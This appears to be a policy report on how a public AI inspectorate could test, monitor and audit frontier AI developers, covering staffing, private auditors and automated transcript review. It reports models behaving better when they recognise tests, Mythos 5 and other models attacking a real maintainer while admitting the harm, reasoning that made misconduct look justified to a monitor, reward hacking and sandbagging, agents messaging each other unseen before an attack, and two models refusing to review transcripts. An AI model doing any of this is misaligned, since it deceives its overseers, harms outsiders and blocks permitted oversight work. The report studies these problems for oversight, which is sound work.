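AI researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". A model can pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect emissions tests.

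Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one of each, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The exact scores depend on the method, since a poor choice of questions lowered them by up to 0.08, and the models rated some companies' transcripts as more test-like than others'.

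A test environment can also reveal who is running it. In 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found that when models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Agents did substantially better if the description was correct and substantially worse if it was wrong.

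A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may respond more strongly to being told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

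If a model behaves well only in the tests it recognises, inspectors learn nothing from those tests. Suppose it recognises four tests in five and never fails those. Then 10,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 2,000 would if the model recognised none of them. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, which would mean 1.5 million failures a day for a model used a billion times a day.

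Testers are already cautious about some tests that find no bad behaviour. In 2026, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted. AISI said it could not conclude from this that they never would, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the test. Another outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A regulator could spend months of staff time on a test and get no usable result.

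Better test design can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests that the models could not reliably tell from real use, but the same design may not work on the next generation of models.

### How AISI replayed its own incident

In October 2026 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had attacked a real project. The researchers took the record of the run up to just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps with simulated tools, so that nothing it did could reach the internet. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

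The edits added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with 16 edits, it carried on attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Every model in this part of the study except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between words and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

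Inspectors of banks and factories learn a lot by questioning staff in private. An inspector who questioned Mythos 5 would have got the right answer but learned little about what it would do in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common such attacks are. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

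| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
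| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack if one looked easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

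Anthropic's newer models may therefore be safer, or just better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the results to better alignment. A regulator that had ordered Anthropic to fix the problem could not tell from these figures whether it had.

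GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better if it believed its targets were real. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. But Mythos 5 was just as sure that its targets were simulated when it attacked a real person. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation, which would give a failed test more weight than a clean one.

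### Rules without a pass mark

An inspector who finds a failure still has to decide whether it breaks a rule. A pill with 80% of the labelled dose fails whichever lab tests it, but many AI rules require developers to assess and reduce serious risks without specifying an acceptable failure rate, which tests count or how hard the tester must try. The EU leaves much of this to the developers. One inspector could excuse GPT-6 Astra's attacks because the model had described the targets as fake, while another could count every attack as a violation because it went outside the model's instructions whether or not the target was real. Human inspectors disagree even when they apply the same written standard, and here they would be applying different ones.

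The definition of a failure can also change a test's result. Jones and colleagues used three measures of whether a model had given dangerous instructions: the probability of one exact sentence, the probability of its most informative word, and the share of answers that contained that word anywhere. The second measure gives higher probabilities than the first, so a model could pass on the first and fail on the second.

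Inspectors who agree on a pass mark can still reach opposite verdicts if the sample is too small. Suppose the rule is "no failures in 1,000 tests". A model that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing, and two inspectors who test it separately will disagree nearly half the time. A developer that can choose its auditor or ask for a retest therefore has a good chance of getting the verdict it wants.

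A regulator could reduce these disputes by publishing the failure rate it will accept for each kind of harm, the number of tests and the scoring rules. For the worst harms, it may be unable to name an acceptable rate and would have to judge the strength of the developer's safeguards instead.

### How inspectors can make up for weak tests

Adversarial testing replaces the random sample with a deliberate search for failures. Testers try to break the model as an attacker would, often with the help of software. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that defeats even the best-defended systems. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, even one that thousands of random tests might have missed. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place, and it gives no failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can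 also err the other way, by turning up failures so rare that no user would ever meet them.

Monitoring real use is like testing a car on the road. It also lets the inspector sample at random again. An inspector who picks 10,000 of last month's conversations at random and finds no failures can be 95% confident that last month's failure rate was below 0.03%. This works only if the developer hands over complete records and the inspector can recognise a failure. Monitoring finds failures after they happen, so it suits harms that a developer can still stop or repair.

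Finding individual failures requires screening every record, and a billion uses a day are far too many for people to read. Automatic monitors can screen them, but they raise false alarms. If 300,000 of those uses are failures, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other uses would raise about 1.27 million alerts a day, of which only 21% would be real. Checking each alert for one minute would take nearly 6,000 inspectors, so a regulator could check only a sample.

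Monitors also miss failures, and one that reads a model's reasoning may miss misconduct when the reasoning contains a false excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

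The third option is to examine the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes while it works. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. It scored above 0.7 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. An inspector could use such a classifier to identify which tests a model is likely to have recognised, without relying on what the model says. The classifier would not show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, because the two abilities vary independently.

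*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had built in the difference themselves, but an inspector would not. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an evaluator who can only send prompts does not have.

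## Could private auditors, insiders or AI tools do part of the work?

The base case for frontier developers needs 292 specialists, excluding support staff (132 resident examiners and 160 evaluators). Few people can do either job today, and AI companies compete to hire them. A public inspectorate could hand some of the work to private auditors, rely on tips from employees, or use AI to read records, but it would have to check the information it got from each.

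### Too few qualified people

Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff the audits Massachusetts is considering. The state would require an annual check of each company's compliance and an evaluation of its models for catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the necessary skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about how a company governs itself. Illinois has already passed its audit law, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the auditors the law calls for as a profession that does not exist.

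METR had only 35 staff in mid-2026, despite offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*. It now has six people working inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of 12 developers would take 72 people, about twice METR's total staff. METR's staff and the 100 or so technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute would together fill less than half of the 292 posts, even if they all dropped their other work.

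The total also doesn't show gaps in particular skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A team with no expert in training data, for example, can't audit that part of the work.

Public bodies recruit from this small group but offer much lower pay. In early 2025 the EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. METR's top salary is more than four times the top of that range.

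A larger budget does not help an agency that can't fill its posts. Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools for the civil service and is not a regulator, spent only £5 million of its £12 million allocation in the year to March 2025, mainly because of slow recruitment, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). That June it had 46 of the promised 70 employees. An AI inspectorate that filled the same share of its posts would have about 105 evaluators instead of 160.

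Training more examiners may take years and won't keep them in the job. *The Auditor*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, argues that checking an AI model takes the same skill as building one, so every qualified examiner either came from a developer or could go and work for one. If that is right, the shortage will last as long as developers are hiring.

### The case for private auditors

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private or non-profit body that audits AI developers, usually under public oversight. According to Irwin, most people working on IVOs in the United States assume that government is too bureaucratic to evaluate such fast-moving technology, and that politics would interfere with funding and staffing. They point to financial auditing, which private firms do under the PCAOB's supervision.

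Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for private auditors, who would use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess the risks of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

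Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI developers, so they have an interest in this market. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for audits. AVERI is seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, slightly more than the $440,000 that the OCC and PCAOB spend. On this evidence, private auditing wouldn't be cheaper than public inspection, but a private body can hire faster and pay scarce specialists more than civil-service rules allow.

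### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on private auditors comes from factories in Gujarat. Alongside their study of extra inspections there, Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the auditors who measured the plants' pollution, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit.

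For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors working on these terms were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment made several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

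An AI regulator could copy the central pool by charging developers a levy and paying the auditors itself. Random assignment is harder, because only a handful of organisations can do the work. Repeating a fifth of the audits would also reveal less than it did in Gujarat, because two competent teams can test the same model and disagree in good faith, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get about the same reading.

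At present, developers choose their own evaluators. METR takes no payment from developers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that displeases a company may be denied access next time. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedent in other fields: audited companies have compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, is too close to the industry through its funders and people who move between the two. One member's chief executive, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the employment check in the forum's own independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending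 job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does nothing about the threat of losing access.

In theory, those gaps would be fairly easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. But if most qualified people have worked for a developer, a cooling-off period keeps some of them out of auditing when they are most needed.

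### How many public staff would remain?

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its size would depend mainly on how much of the private auditors' work it repeated.

Suppose private auditors do all the examining and evaluating in the base case, and public staff repeat a fifth of it, as in Gujarat. Repeating one randomly chosen risk area out of five in each of the 24 evaluations would be better than repeating five evaluations in full, because it would take about the same work and check every developer and auditor.

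| Public task | Basis | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one risk area in each of 24 evaluations | 12 people for a month each time, with 75% of their year available | 32 |
| Re-examine a fifth of the resident examiners' work | 20% of 132 | 26 |
| License auditors, assign them to developers and pay them | Assumption | 10 |
| Investigate serious incidents | Two per developer per year | 7 |
| Management, legal work and support | 40% of the above | 30 |
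| **Total** | | **105** |

Private auditing would reduce the public staff to about 105, a quarter of the 410 in the base case. But the private auditors would still need 292 specialists, and the public body would need another 58 to repeat a fifth of their work. Total demand for specialists would therefore rise by 20%, in a field that already has too few.

An auditor who falsified the results for one risk area would have a 20% chance of facing a repeat test. If that test always exposed the falsehood, the penalty would have to be more than five times the auditor's gain to deter it. Losing its licence would probably be enough, unless there were so few auditors that the regulator couldn't do without one.

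The Great American AI Act, a bill released in Congress in June 2026, would have IVOs licensed by the US standards agency examine each frontier developer twice a year, according to thesythesis.ai. It provides $100 million a year for the programme. At $440,000 each, that would pay for about 227 people, enough for the 105 public staff and about 42% of the private specialists. Developers would have to pay for the rest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill, in which the government would do some of the auditing until private bodies had enough people, according to Irwin.

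### What developers let outsiders see

An auditor without legal powers sees what the company agrees to show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the deepest looks an outsider has had inside a frontier developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the team.

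Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

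Access to company data still made a difference. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had agreed with the previous risk report's conclusion but judged its evidence inadequate. The reviewers noticed, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

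METR's whole assessment took about half a staff-year and covered one question. The base case gives each developer about 24 examiners and evaluators all year round, so the assessment took about 2% as much staff time.

While METR was at work, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It also compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026, in Ukrainian).

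OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The most detailed published terms are Apollo Research's, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
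| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| Can the company block an unfavourable finding? | No | Not for being unfavourable |
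| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The rule on employees' statements is the most restrictive. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal but not what the statement was. Labour inspectors, by contrast, question employees alone so that employees can say things their employer would not confirm.

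A public inspectorate could see the redacted material without publishing it, as bank examiners do. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending complete reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Parliament or Congress would have to give the inspectorate a right of access, because under the present agreements the company decides who has it.

Auditors who work inside a company risk becoming too close to its staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo has the same worry about auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff, yet he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The NRC deals with this risk by moving its resident inspectors after seven years at most. AI evaluators would probably have to move sooner,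 because they may be more tempted than nuclear inspectors by the prospect of jobs and shares at the company they evaluate.

Models may also behave differently depending on who is using them. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. Krywko reports that the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, although the average effect was small. Evaluators who work through a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some of their tests as ordinary customers.

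### Insiders and incident reports

Employees know about many problems long before an inspector could find them. In fiscal 2025, 45% of OSHA's inspections followed complaints, referrals, deaths or catastrophes, and employers must report deaths and severe injuries. The 45% is a share of inspections, not of violations.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, traced who had exposed known frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees, whom no agency had to hire, therefore exposed about as many as auditors and the SEC combined. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how often employees knew and kept quiet.

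A violation that many people know about is hard to keep secret. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The real chance is lower if they all have the same reason for silence, such as shares that would lose value or a fear of never working in the field again. Some employees seem willing to help. AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, and Brundage told Fortune that they "would love to see more accountability".

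The law gives insiders some protection. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. However, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general laws. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

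A regulator needs few resources to receive the incident reports that developers must file, but these reports depend on the company noticing the incident and deciding that it counts. In July, OpenAI did not know that hundreds of its agents were exchanging messages until after the agents had attacked another company, so no employee could have reported it in time.

Tips also create work, because staff must read even those that don't lead to an inspection. OSHA made one inspection for roughly every five complaints it answered in fiscal 2025. The number of tips about AI developers should be small enough for a few people to handle. An inspectorate would do better to use tips to choose which of a company's many internal tests to examine than to justify employing fewer examiners.

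### AI tools that read the records

AI can save the most time on reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the three METR investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in all. That is a year's work for 50 inspectors and would cost $22 million at $440,000 each. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and spent about $400,000 on computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because people working without agents would have read only a sample.

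The agents' accuracy matters as much as their speed. Hall and Thompson gave several models transcripts in which people had already labelled the misconduct. When allowed false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cases of "reward hacking", where an agent cheats to get a higher score, and around 80% of "sandbagging", where an agent hides what it can do.

At these rates, an inspectorate with 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain sandbagging, would get 800 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, and would miss 200 cases. If an inspector could settle each alarm in ten minutes, all 5,750 would take about 960 hours, less than one person's productive year. Catching the other 200 cases would bring many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where nearly every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating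 how common misconduct is.

That estimate comes from the same correction for false alarms that applies to human inspectors. The tool flags 5.75% of the transcripts. Subtracting its 5% false-alarm rate from that figure and from its 80% sensitivity leaves 0.75% and 75%, and dividing the first by the second gives the true rate, 1%. The correction works only if the inspectorate knows the tool's false-alarm rate precisely. If the tool flagged 5.5% of innocent transcripts and the inspectorate assumed 5%, the inspectorate would put sandbagging at about 1.7%.

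More seriously, the inspecting model may have the same faults as the model it inspects. METR's investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators warned that their methods would not have held up if the agents had been deceiving them.

Checking transcripts with models from two developers would catch more sandbagging if the models make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same cases, the second model adds nothing. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the share both miss is probably between 4% and 20%, and an inspectorate should measure it before relying on a second model.

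The inspectorate also has to be able to use the tool. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts in Hall and Thompson's test, though the researchers suspect that a different prompt would have worked. METR needed OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute before it could finish. An inspectorate that rents its tools from the companies it inspects needs a contract or a law that stops them from cutting off its access.

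Checking the tool by hand takes a lot of work. Inspectors would have to read 300 of the transcripts it passed and find no misconduct to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain any. At 50 hours per transcript, this would take more than 11 inspectors a year. Testing the tool on planted violations takes much less work. A tester can tell a model to sabotage a task, delete the instruction from the record and check whether the tool flags the transcript. About 100 such cases would give a fair estimate of the share of violations the tool catches. Staged misconduct may be easier to spot than real misconduct, so the inspectorate would still need to read some ordinary transcripts.

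Simple compliance checks are easier to automate. Software can confirm that a developer filed its report on time, ran every test it promised, and released the same model version it tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and to monitor fast-changing parts of a system continuously. Automation would help most with the thousands of AI systems used in hiring, credit and similar areas. Inspecting 10% of 10,000 such systems would take 115 to 400 inspectors. If software did half the work of each inspection, the same number of inspectors could cover 20%.

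The reduction in inspectorate staff would be smaller for frontier developers. If AI tools halved the number of evaluators from 160 to 80, the base case would fall only from 410 people to about 300, because the 132 resident examiners would still be needed. Hiring people to test the tools would offset part of that reduction, and the remaining evaluators would need to be skilled enough to recognise when a tool was wrong.
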